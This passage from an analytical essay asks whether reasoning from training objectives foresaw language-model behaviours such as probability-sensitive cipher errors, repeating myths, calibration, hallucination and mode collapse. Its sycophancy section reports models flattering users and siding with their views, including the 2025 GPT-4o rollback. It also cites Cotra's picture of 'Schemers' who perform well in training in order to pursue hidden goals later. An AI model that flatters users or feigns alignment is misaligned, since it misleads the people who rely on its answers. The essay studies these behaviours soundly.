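The journal article describes no preregistration, and McCoy and colleagues announced the predictions and the results together in the preprint. They say that in most of their experiments they first analyzed the training and then ran a test, and there is no particular reason to doubt this. But GPT-4 had been public since March 2023, and anyone could have tried a few ciphers on it before writing down a prediction. No dated record shows that the predictions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came before the tests.

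The preprint acknowledges that some of the failures were already known. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues had shown that models did arithmetic better with numbers that were common in their training text. McKenzie and colleagues had found that models asked to repeat a sentence containing a typo often corrected it, an error similar to turning "owl" into "own". Davis and Arkoudas had each reported that GPT-4 was bad at counting, and Bubeck and colleagues had discussed the limits of producing text one word at a time. At about the same time as the preprint, Wu and colleagues independently found that models did worse on unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as running Python code that counts from one instead of zero.

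A well-read researcher in the summer of 2023 would therefore have expected rare tasks to be harder, and might have guessed that improbable answers would be too. She seems least likely to have predicted from this earlier work that the probability of the output would matter more than that of the input. From Razeghi's result alone, she might even have suspected that inputs were the main problem.

The derivation changed between the two versions. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues applied Bayes' rule only to output probability, and based their prediction about rare tasks on the general observation that networks improve with more examples. In the journal version, they derived all three effects from noise in the likelihood and added a prediction that task frequency should matter more reliably than input probability. The new argument is more unified and may well be correct, but their own experiments had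 already shown the added result, so it is unclear whether they fitted the prediction to it.

The three additional models provide a better test because they came out after the September 2023 preprint, so nobody could have known then how they would do. Gemini 1.0 came out in December 2023, the version of Claude 3 that McCoy and colleagues tested is dated February 29, 2024, and Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. The journal received the manuscript on December 19, 2023, so they must have added the Claude 3 results during review.

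The three new models mostly behaved as predicted. The journal version tests the effect of output probability on five tasks, and the effect was significant in 13 of the 15 combinations of task and new model. The exceptions were Gemini on the cipher, where it scored zero throughout, and Claude 3 on acronyms, where its scores left room for an effect but none appeared. The results for rare tasks were more mixed. All three new models were better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse, and at joining first letters than second letters. But Llama 3 showed no significant difference between the temperature conversion and the similar formula, and Claude 3 did well on some rare ciphers. Claude 3 still had a peak in accuracy at a shift of 13, but McCoy and colleagues infer that it had a more general way of decoding than the other models.

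These results count as foresight, but they support the theory less than the tally suggests. By 2024 the GPT-4 results were public, and a forecaster who knew nothing about training objectives could have made much the same predictions by assuming that the next model would behave like the last one. The new models show that the effect is general, but they provide little evidence that foreseeing it required reasoning from the objective.

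### What would have counted against the theory?

Besides its comparative claims, which any favorable setting can support, the preprint makes a stricter claim that models will show the predicted pattern whenever they are not close to perfect. This would be false if a model made many mistakes on ciphers but made them equally often with probable and improbable answers.

When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to work through shift ciphers step by step, decoding improved greatly but encoding seemed to get worse. Accuracy still peaked at common shifts, and the models still decoded more accurately when the answer was probable. The researchers found the same effects when they gave models several worked examples instead of one, so the stricter version of the prediction held, at least in these tests.

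The results' connection to next-word prediction is less clear. McCoy and colleagues grant that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any system that learns statistically would probably be sensitive to the frequency of tasks. A model trained to fill in missing words, for example, should show both effects. The evidence therefore strongly favors the view that these models are statistical learners shaped by Internet text over the view that they simply apply the rule for a cipher. It barely favors next-word prediction over other ways of learning from the same text, because the predictions derive mostly from the training data rather than the objective.

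People show some of the same tendencies. In 2013 Gibson and colleagues found that readers given "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues think people decoding the altered messages might well write "own" for "owl" too. They expect people to be less affected than models overall, but they did not test any people.

The preprint also uses a loose standard for what supports its theory. It treats changes in a model's accuracy between prompts as another ember of autoregression. In one experiment, GPT-4 became better at applying a formula after the researchers added a sentence saying only that it must return an answer based on an input. They had included the sentence as a control and could not see how it supplied any information. They concluded that models are highly sensitive to wording, which is true, but the theory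 gave no reason to expect this sentence to help rather than hurt.

McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks, and they took this as support for their approach. Their argument is reasonable, since a Python program that shifts letters works equally well on ordinary and unusual sentences. But it means that an analyst can treat either success or failure as confirming the approach, depending on which part of the system they stress.

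### The test on o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. This made it possible to test the effect of a second training objective. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave the preview some of the same tasks.

Output probability still mattered for o1 in all four tasks tested. On the cipher, o1 scored 47% when the answers were least probable and 92% when they were most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. Users can't see o1's reasoning, but OpenAI reports its length.

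o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks, but many of its scores were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference. The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder, and the effect of task rarity reappeared in both. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. When the hidden messages were less probable, it was better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12. In the acronym task, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but used far more tokens on the second-letter version. For three of the five tasks, however, token counts were almost the same for the common and rare versions.

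McCoy and colleagues conclude that reasoning training can reduce the sensitivity to probability but may not remove it. The evidence supports this for rare tasks, but it shows little sign of a reduction on the cipher. The newer model, o1, was much more accurate overall than GPT-4, but the accuracy gap between the most and least probable answers was 45 percentage points for o1 and 38 for GPT-4. GPT-4 made 1.8 times as many errors on the least probable answers as on the most probable, and o1 made 6.6 times as many.

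The researchers describe both the improvement and the remaining effect as "consistent with the teleological perspective", since the reasoning objective explains the improvement and next-word prediction explains the remaining effect. It is hard to see which likely result would have counted against that perspective. They could have inferred that reasoning training had outweighed the earlier phase if the effect had disappeared, or that it had not if o1 had done no better than GPT-4. In the introduction, they mention that o1 might be less susceptible and that it might still show the effects, but they don't say how likely each outcome is or how large an effect they expect. A theory that includes two objectives with opposing effects can't predict much without some estimate of their relative strength.

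The prediction would have been hard to reconcile with o1 doing better on improbable answers than on probable ones, or making many errors unrelated to probability. The first result was always unlikely. The second was a real possibility, since a model that had learned to apply the cipher letter by letter might have made errors at random. The o1 result counts against the expectation that reasoning training would produce that kind of model.

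The researchers offer two possible causes. The model may favor probable text with each word it generates, including in its hidden reasoning. It may also compare several lines of reasoning and select one partly because it leads to a more plausible answer. The published data do not distinguish between these causes because they include the length of the reasoning but not its text.

### Reasoning models since o1

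A small experiment on DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning is visible, offers some evidence of the second cause. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that R1 decoded a shift cipher correctly but repeatedly expressed doubt in its reasoning because the answer "does not make sense in English." R1 failed all five attempts to encode a short phrase, each time getting one letter wrong or swapping two neighboring letters. Success at decoding and failure at encoding matches the direction of McCoy and colleagues' asymmetry. But the encoding test used only one phrase, and the message R1 decoded was also improbable.

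*CipherBank* (2025) sorts the mistakes that models make when they decode records containing details such as names and salaries. All the models often got names wrong in two of the ciphers. This roughly fits the theory, since names are relatively improbable text. The comparison is loose, however, because mistakes in names are also harder to correct from context, and the error counts do not compare common names with rare ones.

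Some later models still had difficulty with rare ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Prabhakar and colleagues in which even Llama 3.1 405B did well on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 but worse on the rest. *Strategy-Induct* proposes a way of generating better instructions for a task, and these instructions helped most with the less common shifts. They also helped some weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini on its lowest setting. One suggested reason is that the instructions explained what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, rare shifts were difficult partly because the models lacked a step that a prompt could supply. This is consistent with the account given by McCoy and colleagues, who never claimed that rare ciphers were impossible.

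A more direct approach is to measure the prior itself. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) asks a model to infer which shift produced a coded text, but uses texts that give no real evidence for any shift. The answers show which shifts the model favors without evidence. A researcher who knew a model's prior could predict how often it would make each error and publish the figures before running the test, instead of predicting only that one score would be higher than another.

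None of these later studies compares probable and improbable answers, with everything else held equal, on a reasoning model newer than o1. The effect of output probability is well established for models from 2023 and 2024, but the evidence for later models is therefore indirect. Accuracy on the original tasks may no longer be informative, because a model that decodes every message has no errors to compare. Harder ciphers or counts of reasoning tokens would still be informative. If a new model often failed on the harder ciphers, but no more often when the hidden message was nonsense, that would cast serious doubt on the theory.

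## Five claimed successes and their dates

Language models repeat popular myths, have a fair idea of how often they are right, flatter their users, make things up, and tend to give the same answer repeatedly. Researchers have derived all five behaviors from training objectives. How strongly these apparent successes support the method depends on what the researchers wrote before the behaviors were public, and on whether someone who ignored the objective would have expected the same behaviors.

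### Repeating popular myths

In 2021 GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack, a common but false belief. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is probable given the training text. They contrasted it with failures to learn, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643).

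Larger models reach a lower log loss, so they match their training text more closely. Lin and colleagues reasoned that larger models should therefore make fewer mistakes like the one in multiplication but produce more imitative falsehoods. The claim was bold because larger models did better on most tests at the time.

The researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. They tried a first batch on the largest GPT-3 and threw out the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted. The best model result was 58% truthful answers, from GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. A person with Internet access scored 94%.

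| Model | Parameters | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 37% | 73% | 14% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 20% | 98% | 18% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million | 44% | 54% | 10% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 6 billion | 27% | 90% | 18% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 35% | 69% | 12% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 29% | 90% | 21% |
| UnifiedQA | 60 million | 58% | 49% | 8% |
| UnifiedQA | 2.8 billion | 54% | 65% | 19% |

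In all four families the largest model was less truthful than the smallest, as predicted, but it also gave more answers that were both true and informative. The small models avoided falsehood partly by saying very little. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light and that you can't see anything if you smash it, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Truthfulness therefore fell both because larger models repeat more myths and because they make more claims that could be false. The derivation covers only the repetition of myths.

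Throwing out questions that GPT-3 answered correctly was bound to lower its score, but this doesn't explain the whole trend. GPT-Neo/J, a family of open models similar to GPT-3, showed the same trend, although nobody had filtered the questions against those models. On the 380 unfiltered questions, the average truth score fell from 0.38 to 0.28 between the smallest and largest GPT-3. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. So the wording of the questions probably didn't cause the larger models' errors.

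It is harder to establish that anyone expected the trend beforehand. OpenAI dates *TruthfulQA* to September 8, 2021, and the derivation appears in the same paper as the results. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on a model called Gopher, says that Lin and colleagues had "hypothesised — and found" the trend. They may well have hypothesised it first, but no separate record confirms this. Lin and colleagues were also looking at GPT-3's answers while they wrote the questions, so they knew that it repeated myths.

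TruthfulQA did predict that making GPT-3 five times larger would be unlikely to improve its score dramatically, and that further training on objectives other than imitating web text would be more promising. In February 2022 Evans, Lin and Hilton compared several newer models. OpenAI had achieved large gains by training GPT-3 on human feedback and demonstrations, while Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and no such training, had improved much less. This supports the prediction, although Hilton had helped build WebGPT, one of the OpenAI systems, and may already have known how it was doing.

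The prediction about size held up less well. An Anthropic model did repeat the downward trend when it had no special prompt. But three newer families improved with size: OpenAI's InstructGPT, Gopher, and a version of the Anthropic model trained to behave as if it had been given a long prompt about being helpful and honest. Gopher's improvement is the hardest to reconcile with the theory, because Gopher had only been pretrained. However, its training text contained more science than GPT-3's, which could explain the improvement.

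In January 2025 the researchers wrote in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the trend "does not continue even for base models", though they were unsure whether this held when models write out their answers. They thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, was probably close to human performance on a new version of the test with two choices per question. They made this version because *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) had shown that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the old multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. Most models' scores on the two versions were closely correlated, so such tricks probably don't explain the old results.

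The derivation seems to have failed at the step from matching the training text to repeating its myths. That text also contains articles that correct the myths and quizzes with the right answers printed below. A model better at using context may give the correct answer because the question looks like a quiz question, so log loss is compatible with a trend in either direction. Lin and colleagues deserve credit for predicting a trend that most people would not have guessed and that held for the models of 2021. Their prediction showed some foresight about models that came soon afterward, but the part about size did not hold for later ones.

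### Knowing how often they are right

Expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so a base model should be well calibrated. Anyone could have applied this reasoning to question answering as soon as language models could answer questions.

The first results contradicted what such a forecaster would have predicted. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) examined whether three models were well calibrated and concluded that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no." T5 and BART had not been trained by simple next-word prediction, but the third model, GPT-2, had.

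DeepMind's report of promising calibration for Gopher on exam questions led researchers at Anthropic to try various ways of presenting multiple-choice questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that base models were well calibrated if the prompt labelled the possible answers with letters and the model had only to give a letter. Calibration generally improved with size across models from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Including a few worked examples also helped.

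The letters matter because one answer can have many wordings. A model that is 80% sure the first US president was Washington might assign 50% to "Washington" and 30% to "George Washington", so neither probability matches its confidence in the answer. When the answer is a lettered option, the full 80% goes to its letter.

Kadavath and colleagues found that models given lettered options were well calibrated even on the TruthfulQA questions. Larger models also did no worse than smaller ones in this format. So by July 2022 there was already some evidence that the tendency of larger models to give more false answers depended on the format of the question.

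Other formats gave worse results. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got worse. The largest model chose this option too rarely, and showing it 20 examples didn't help. When asked whether a proposed answer was true or false, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. When it judged its own answers without examples, it was poorly calibrated and typically gave probabilities near 50%.

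The argument from log loss implies calibration only on average over text like the training text, so these failures on a particular kind of exam question don't refute it. But for the same reason, nobody could have concluded from it in advance that they should use letters and avoid "none of the above". The researchers learned that by experimenting.

Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which looked badly calibrated. The researchers called this unsurprising because RLHF pushes a model toward whatever earns the most reward, but they don't mention having predicted it.

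A simple correction, raising the temperature, largely removed the problem on three sets of questions. The temperature is a number by which the logarithms of a model's probabilities are divided before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. At the value used, 2.5, odds of 19 to 1 shrink to about 3.2 to 1, so 95% confidence becomes 76%. The models' probabilities had apparently kept most of the information about which answers were doubtful, but were too extreme.

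In March 2023, OpenAI published a chart of GPT-4's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on part of a large set of exam questions. The error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. Kadavath and colleagues had published the same pattern eight months earlier, so a forecaster who assumed that GPT-4 would behave like Anthropic's models would have done as well as one who reasoned from log loss.

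The theory adds most where it predicts exceptions, as it did for step-by-step mathematics in the 2025 study by Nakkiran and colleagues. Copying the earlier results would not have produced this prediction. But the researchers published the prediction together with its test, so it has no earlier date.

The success on calibration is a retrodiction. It is a fairly good one because the mathematics is so old, but researchers learned from the results which questions the mathematics applied to.

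### Flattering the user

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the clearest early warning, *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, on September 21, 2021. Cotra (2021) compared training an AI to a child hiring an adult to run a company the child has inherited. The candidates include Saints, who want what the child wants, Sycophants, who seek short-term approval in ways that turn out badly later, and Schemers, who perform well so they can pursue their own goals once hired. All three could do well in the interview, and Cotra argued that training might likewise produce any of them.

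The derivation of the Sycophant is short. If people reward answers they like, and they like some answers for reasons other than quality, training will strengthen whatever pleases them. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had already shown part of this in 2020. They trained a model to write summaries that people preferred, and found that pushing too hard for a high predicted rating produced repetitive and sometimes offensive summaries. A summary could therefore have a high predicted rating and still be poor, but the result wasn't flattery.

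Cotra's forecast was also loose. She gave three possible outcomes without odds, and she was mainly concerned with systems much more powerful than those of 2021. Using only common sense, someone could have made the same prediction about anyone whose job depends on being liked. So although the forecast came early, its success would not strongly favor her reasoning over common sense, the most obvious alternative.

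The first large test came in December 2022. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a description of the user, including the user's opinions, and then asked whether they agreed with a claim. One claim was that most recent research on open-ended text generation was on the wrong track. Models with at least 22 billion parameters strongly tended to side with the user.

This apparent success for Cotra is doubtful because RLHF does not seem to have caused the tendency. It grew with model size, but the amount of RLHF made little difference, and it was already present at zero steps of RLHF. If the model at zero steps was a base model, then next-word prediction produced the flattery without any training on human approval.

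The forum post *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* calls this startling. A well-calibrated base model should not be nearly certain that the assistant agrees with the user, because the prompt contains no information about the assistant. The post reports very different results from running Anthropic's questions on OpenAI's models. The figures for the questions about language research are below.

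| Model | Training after pretraining | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|
| curie | None | 48% |
| davinci | None | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | None | 57% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Sample answers | 53% |
| text-davinci-001 | Highly rated answers | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | Highly rated answers | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 93% |

A reader suggested that the prompt's wording might be responsible, so the author added the phrase "I believe the best answer is" and ran some models again. The author reported in the post's comments that the changes were small and inconsistent. Davinci's agreement rate rose from 53.7% to 56.7%, while the newer davinci-002's fell from 53.5% to 52.6%. A commenter with access to the GPT-4 base model measured 56.7% agreement on 1,000 questions.

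One likely explanation is that Anthropic's model at zero steps was not a pure base model. The company usually began by training the model to act as if its input followed a prompt of fourteen sample conversations, in which the assistant was always polite and helpful. A model that had learned to imitate such a character might well agree with everyone. If so, the evidence from Perez and colleagues suggests that imitating an agreeable assistant is enough to produce flattery, but it doesn't show that next-word training on ordinary text does so.

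OpenAI's text-davinci-002 also reached that result without reinforcement learning. OpenAI had continued next-word training on answers written by people and on model answers that raters had given top marks, so human approval influenced the model through the choice of examples. This fits a broad version of Cotra's argument, which covers any kind of selection for approval, better than a narrow version about reinforcement learning. But text-davinci-001 went through the same kind of training and reached only 60%, so the training method can't fully explain the result.

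In October 2023 Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, examined whether people prefer flattering answers. They found flattery in five AI assistants from several companies. In data on human preferences, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and they sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. This is direct evidence for the most important step in the derivation. The researchers also found some flattery before reinforcement learning began, and concluded that earlier training probably contributed.

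The closest thing to an experiment on the cause happened by accident. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become absurdly flattering. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI blamed overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which had weakened the influence of other rewards that had kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users in a trial liked it, which is an example of the problem Cotra described. A few days later OpenAI restored the earlier version.

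The diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't check it by repeating the training without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the company published an unusual amount of detail. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had called its first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service failure. In May 2026 he was still filing new research under sycophancy, including an Anthropic study of how people ask its model Claude for personal guidance.

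Cotra's warning counts as foresight because she published it more than a year before the first large test. She deserves modest credit, since she said only that it could happen and many people would have agreed. She was largely right about the role of approval, although reinforcement learning turned out to be only one of the ways approval can shape a model.

### Making things up

In November 2023, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published a theory of hallucination, a language model's production of fluent statements with no basis in fact. Researchers were already writing about this fault by 2021, when Lin and colleagues cited several papers on false statements by models, from small inaccuracies to what they called wild hallucinations.

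Their argument starts from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. By this method, about 2,000 / 10,000, or 20%, of the birthdays mentioned in new text from the same source will belong to people whose birthdays are not in the collection.

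A calibrated model reproduces the frequencies of its training text, so it should assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It can't infer these dates from anything else about a person, and with 365 days to choose from, nearly every guess will be wrong. The model must therefore make up birthdays at least about 20% of the time, minus an allowance for any miscalibration.

This differs from both causes that Lin and colleagues had identified in 2021, because the model in this argument has learned its training text as well as possible, and the text need not contain any falsehoods. The argument also implies that hallucination has no such statistical floor for facts that appear repeatedly or that a model can calculate. Kalai and Vempala pointed out that references to books and articles usually appear more than once, so their theory does not explain invented references, which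 were among the most notorious hallucinations.

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the argument to errors in general. It shows that a base model's rate of false output is at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid, with some allowances. A model that can't tell true statements from plausible false ones will therefore produce false ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem persists after post-training because tests give no credit for "I don't know".

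Together, the two parts of the account can explain almost any result. If a post-trained model hallucinates less than the bound, its loss of calibration explains why, since the bound applies only to calibrated models. If it still hallucinates a lot, tests that reward guessing explain that. Both explanations could be true, but because the account fits either outcome, neither outcome is much evidence for it.

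Researchers already knew in 2023 that models were worse on obscure facts, and McCoy and colleagues had shown it with birthdays. The new and testable part was a minimum error rate derived from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Outsiders can't count this share in most commercial training data, but researchers can set it in small experiments. In 2025 Miao and Kearns did so, and found that hallucination increased with the share. They also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models less well calibrated, reduced hallucination by up to 40%. Common sense might have suggested the first result, but the second follows much more naturally from the theory.

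Kalai and colleagues also proposed changing the tests so that the instructions state a penalty of t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold. A right answer would earn one point and abstaining would earn none. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points if it answers, so it should answer. At 70% the expected score is −0.2, so it should abstain. If developers trained models on tests like this and the models still guessed when their confidence was below the threshold, that would cast doubt on the paper's view of post-training.

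The explanation of why language models hallucinate is a retrodiction, since researchers had known about the problem for years. The link between hallucination, calibration and facts that appear only once in the training data counts as foresight, though so far it has been shown only in models much smaller than commercial ones.

### Losing variety

Reinforcement learning favors the answer with the highest expected reward, so it should make a model's answers less varied. Kadavath and colleagues mentioned this tendency in July 2022. That November, there seemed to be a vivid example of it.

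Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by a researcher who writes as janus, described an odd behavior of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 called mode collapse, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs. When writing open-ended text, for example, text-davinci-002 could assign about 99% probability to one exact phrasing. The original title ended with "due to RLHF", and one forum commenter called that cause almost certain.

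The derivation is easy to write down. Developers who use reinforcement learning usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The best policy then gives each answer x a probability proportional to

p(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

where p(x) is the original probability, r(x) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that one answer has a probability of 70% and another has 30%, that the first earns one more point, and that β is 0.5. The odds on the first answer rise from about 2.3 to about 17, so its probability goes from 70% to about 95%.

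But OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. It had used the further next-word training on highly rated answers described above, and text-davinci-003 was the model trained with RLHF. Janus added a correction to the top of *Mysteries of mode collapse* and wrote a separate one, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, so that more people would see it. Janus could not remember how the idea that the model used RLHF "got elevated to an unquestioned assumption", and advised readers to replace "RLHF" with "mystery method" wherever it appeared.

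That the post still made sense after this substitution shows how little the explanation had depended on the objective. A new derivation is just as easy. If raters choose which answers to train on, log loss pushes the model toward probabilities proportional to

p(x) × P(top mark | x)

If raters give top marks to 80% of the examples of the first of the same two answers and 10% of the examples of the second, the products are 0.56 and 0.03, so the first answer again ends up with about 95%. Anyone who had seen the collapse and believed in either method could easily have derived it.

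In janus's defense, OpenAI called the two methods similar, and both used the same data on what people liked. Janus's observations about the model's behavior also stand. The mistake was to treat them as evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

Such evidence has to come from comparing models trained in different ways. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* describes early comparisons that used entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 showed more collapse than models trained with RLHF, and in some cases the RLHF models' outputs were more varied than those of base models. These results suggest that the original title was wrong about more than one model.

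Later results are harder to reconcile. Across 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, successive versions of GPT-3 were less and less able to write as different imagined authors. Nakkiran and colleagues found that preference tuning harmed calibration more than training on sample answers did. Calibration and variety are different, but both decline when a model becomes too confident. The effect probably depends on the examples, the reward and the strength of the penalty as well as the type of objective.

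Whether less variety is a problem also depends on what the developers want. If a user asks whether something is true and the model's probability is 80%, a helpful assistant should answer "probably" every time. A base model that matched the frequencies in its training text might say "yes" in 80% of its answers and "no" in the rest. In that case, less variety in the wording is a sign that training worked, and anyone predicting "collapse" would have to specify which kind of variety will disappear.

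The general idea that maximizing reward narrows a model's output had been stated before November 2022, but Janus's explanation of text-davinci-002 was an accommodation. Janus started from behavior that was already visible and attributed it to an objective that OpenAI had not used.

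## In-context learning: who expected it and what they expected

A method of prediction can also fail because the people who use it never ask about an important behavior. In-context learning is the usual example. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to remove stray characters from words, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", it succeeded 8% of the time with no solved examples in the prompt and 67% of the time with 100 solved examples, although its weights stayed the same. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, and people sometimes claim that nobody anticipated this ability.

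That claim is too strong. By 2001, researchers had deliberately trained networks to learn this way. OpenAI speculated about something close to it in language models in early 2019, and a team at DeepMind derived it from log loss that May. But none of them estimated how large a language model would have to be to do this, or how well it would do it.

### From 2001 to GPT-2

In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and carries a memory forward, on many problems of the same kind. The network could then learn a new problem of that kind from examples while its weights stayed fixed. It did so through its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes an input. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a slow process that adjusts the weights produces a faster learning process inside the network. *Language Models are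 Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes its own approach as similar.

Hochreiter's team chose the problems and arranged the training so that the network had to learn quickly to succeed. They showed that such learning was possible, but their result gave no particular reason to expect it from a network trained on ordinary text.

The first signs of in-context learning in OpenAI's language models came in 2018. OpenAI had trained its first GPT model on a few thousand books and planned to adapt it to each task by fine-tuning, which means further training on labeled examples. But it reported that the model could begin to do some tasks without fine-tuning. For example, the researchers classified movie reviews by adding the word "very" to the end of each one and checking whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming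 next. This was right about 80% of the time, roughly as good as classic methods. The model still did worse than a very simple baseline at answering questions.

OpenAI noticed these abilities after training the model, so the note doesn't count as a forecast of them. The review prompt also contained no solved examples. But OpenAI reported that performance on such tasks rose steadily as the model got better at predicting text, which gave readers a trend they could extrapolate.

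*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, February 2019), which introduced GPT-2, gave a reason to expect the trend. A translation exercise can be written as a single text containing an instruction, an English sentence and its French translation. A model that predicts every part of this text as well as possible must also predict the French part as well as possible. So the best text predictor is also the best translator, at least for text in that form. This argument did not establish whether training would produce a model anywhere near the best predictor. In early experiments, large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with ordinary labeled training.

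Web pages are messier than exercises, but they also contain demonstrations of tasks, as when a writer quotes a French phrase and then explains it in English. Radford and colleagues speculated that a model with enough capacity would begin to "learn to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in natural language sequences", because doing so would help it predict them. They based this prediction almost entirely on the training objective.

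The researchers called their tests zero-shot, which normally means the model sees no examples, but for two of the tasks they put examples in the prompt. To get a translation, they gave GPT-2 pairs of English and French sentences joined by equals signs, then a new sentence and an equals sign. From French into English it scored 11.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. GPT-2's score still surprised the researchers, because they had tried to remove all foreign-language pages from the training text and had left only about 10 megabytes of French. With sample questions and answers in its prompt, GPT-2 answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while the smallest version of the model answered no more than 1%.

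Prompts with solved examples were published 15 months before the GPT-3 paper. Radford and colleagues used the examples to indicate the task and the format of the answer, and did not report how scores changed with the number of examples. They published their speculation together with the results, so there is no dated record of it from before the GPT-2 tests, though it did come before the tests on every larger model.

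### Deriving it from log loss

Ortega, Wang and colleagues published the general derivation on May 8, 2019, in the report *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. A simple version involves only two coins.

Suppose every training document is a series of coin tosses. Half of the documents come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and half from one that lands heads 10% of the time. Only the tosses indicate which coin produced a document. Before the first toss, the best estimate of the probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

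A head is nine times as likely from one coin as from the other. After one head, the odds are therefore 9 to 1 that the document comes from the coin that favors heads. After two heads they are 81 to 1, and after three they are 729 to 1. The best prediction for the fourth toss is then

(729/730) × 0.9 + (1/730) × 0.1 ≈ 0.899

The table compares a predictor that adapts in this way with one that ignores the earlier tosses. The losses are averages over all documents, including those that begin with tails or a mixture.

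| Toss | Best prediction for heads, if all earlier tosses were heads | Average loss when adapting | Average loss without adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.471 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 0.890 | 0.408 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0.366 | 0.693 |
| Long run | 0.900 | 0.325 | 0.693 |

A predictor that ignores the earlier tosses can do no better than predicting 0.5 every time, so its loss stays at that of a pure guess. Training that lowers log loss therefore favors a model that adapts as it reads. The weights don't have to change for the model to adapt, because they can hold a fixed rule for turning the earlier tosses into a prediction. For these two coins, the rule depends only on how many more heads than tails have come up.

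Ortega and colleagues prove this for any collection of processes that might have produced a sequence. The predictor with the lowest expected loss averages the predictions of all the processes, weighting each process by how probable it is given the sequence so far, so the weights change with every new observation. They also trained a recurrent network with just 20 memory cells on tosses of coins with unknown biases. Its memory came to track the numbers of heads and tails much as the theory implied.

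Ortega and colleagues also argued in the report that meta-learning can arise spontaneously, without anyone preparing a set of tasks, a point that bears closely on language models. A network with a finite memory that reads one endless stream must return to some memory state again and again. Each return in effect starts a new short sequence, and the source producing it may be in a different condition from last time, so training on the stream resembles training on many tasks. They warned that developers could not easily control what such a network would learn to do, and that some of it might be undesirable.

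This comes close to predicting that a network trained on a huge body of text would learn to learn. But Ortega and colleagues wrote about predictors and agents in general and never applied the argument to language models, although GPT-2 had been public for almost three months.

### What the derivation leaves open

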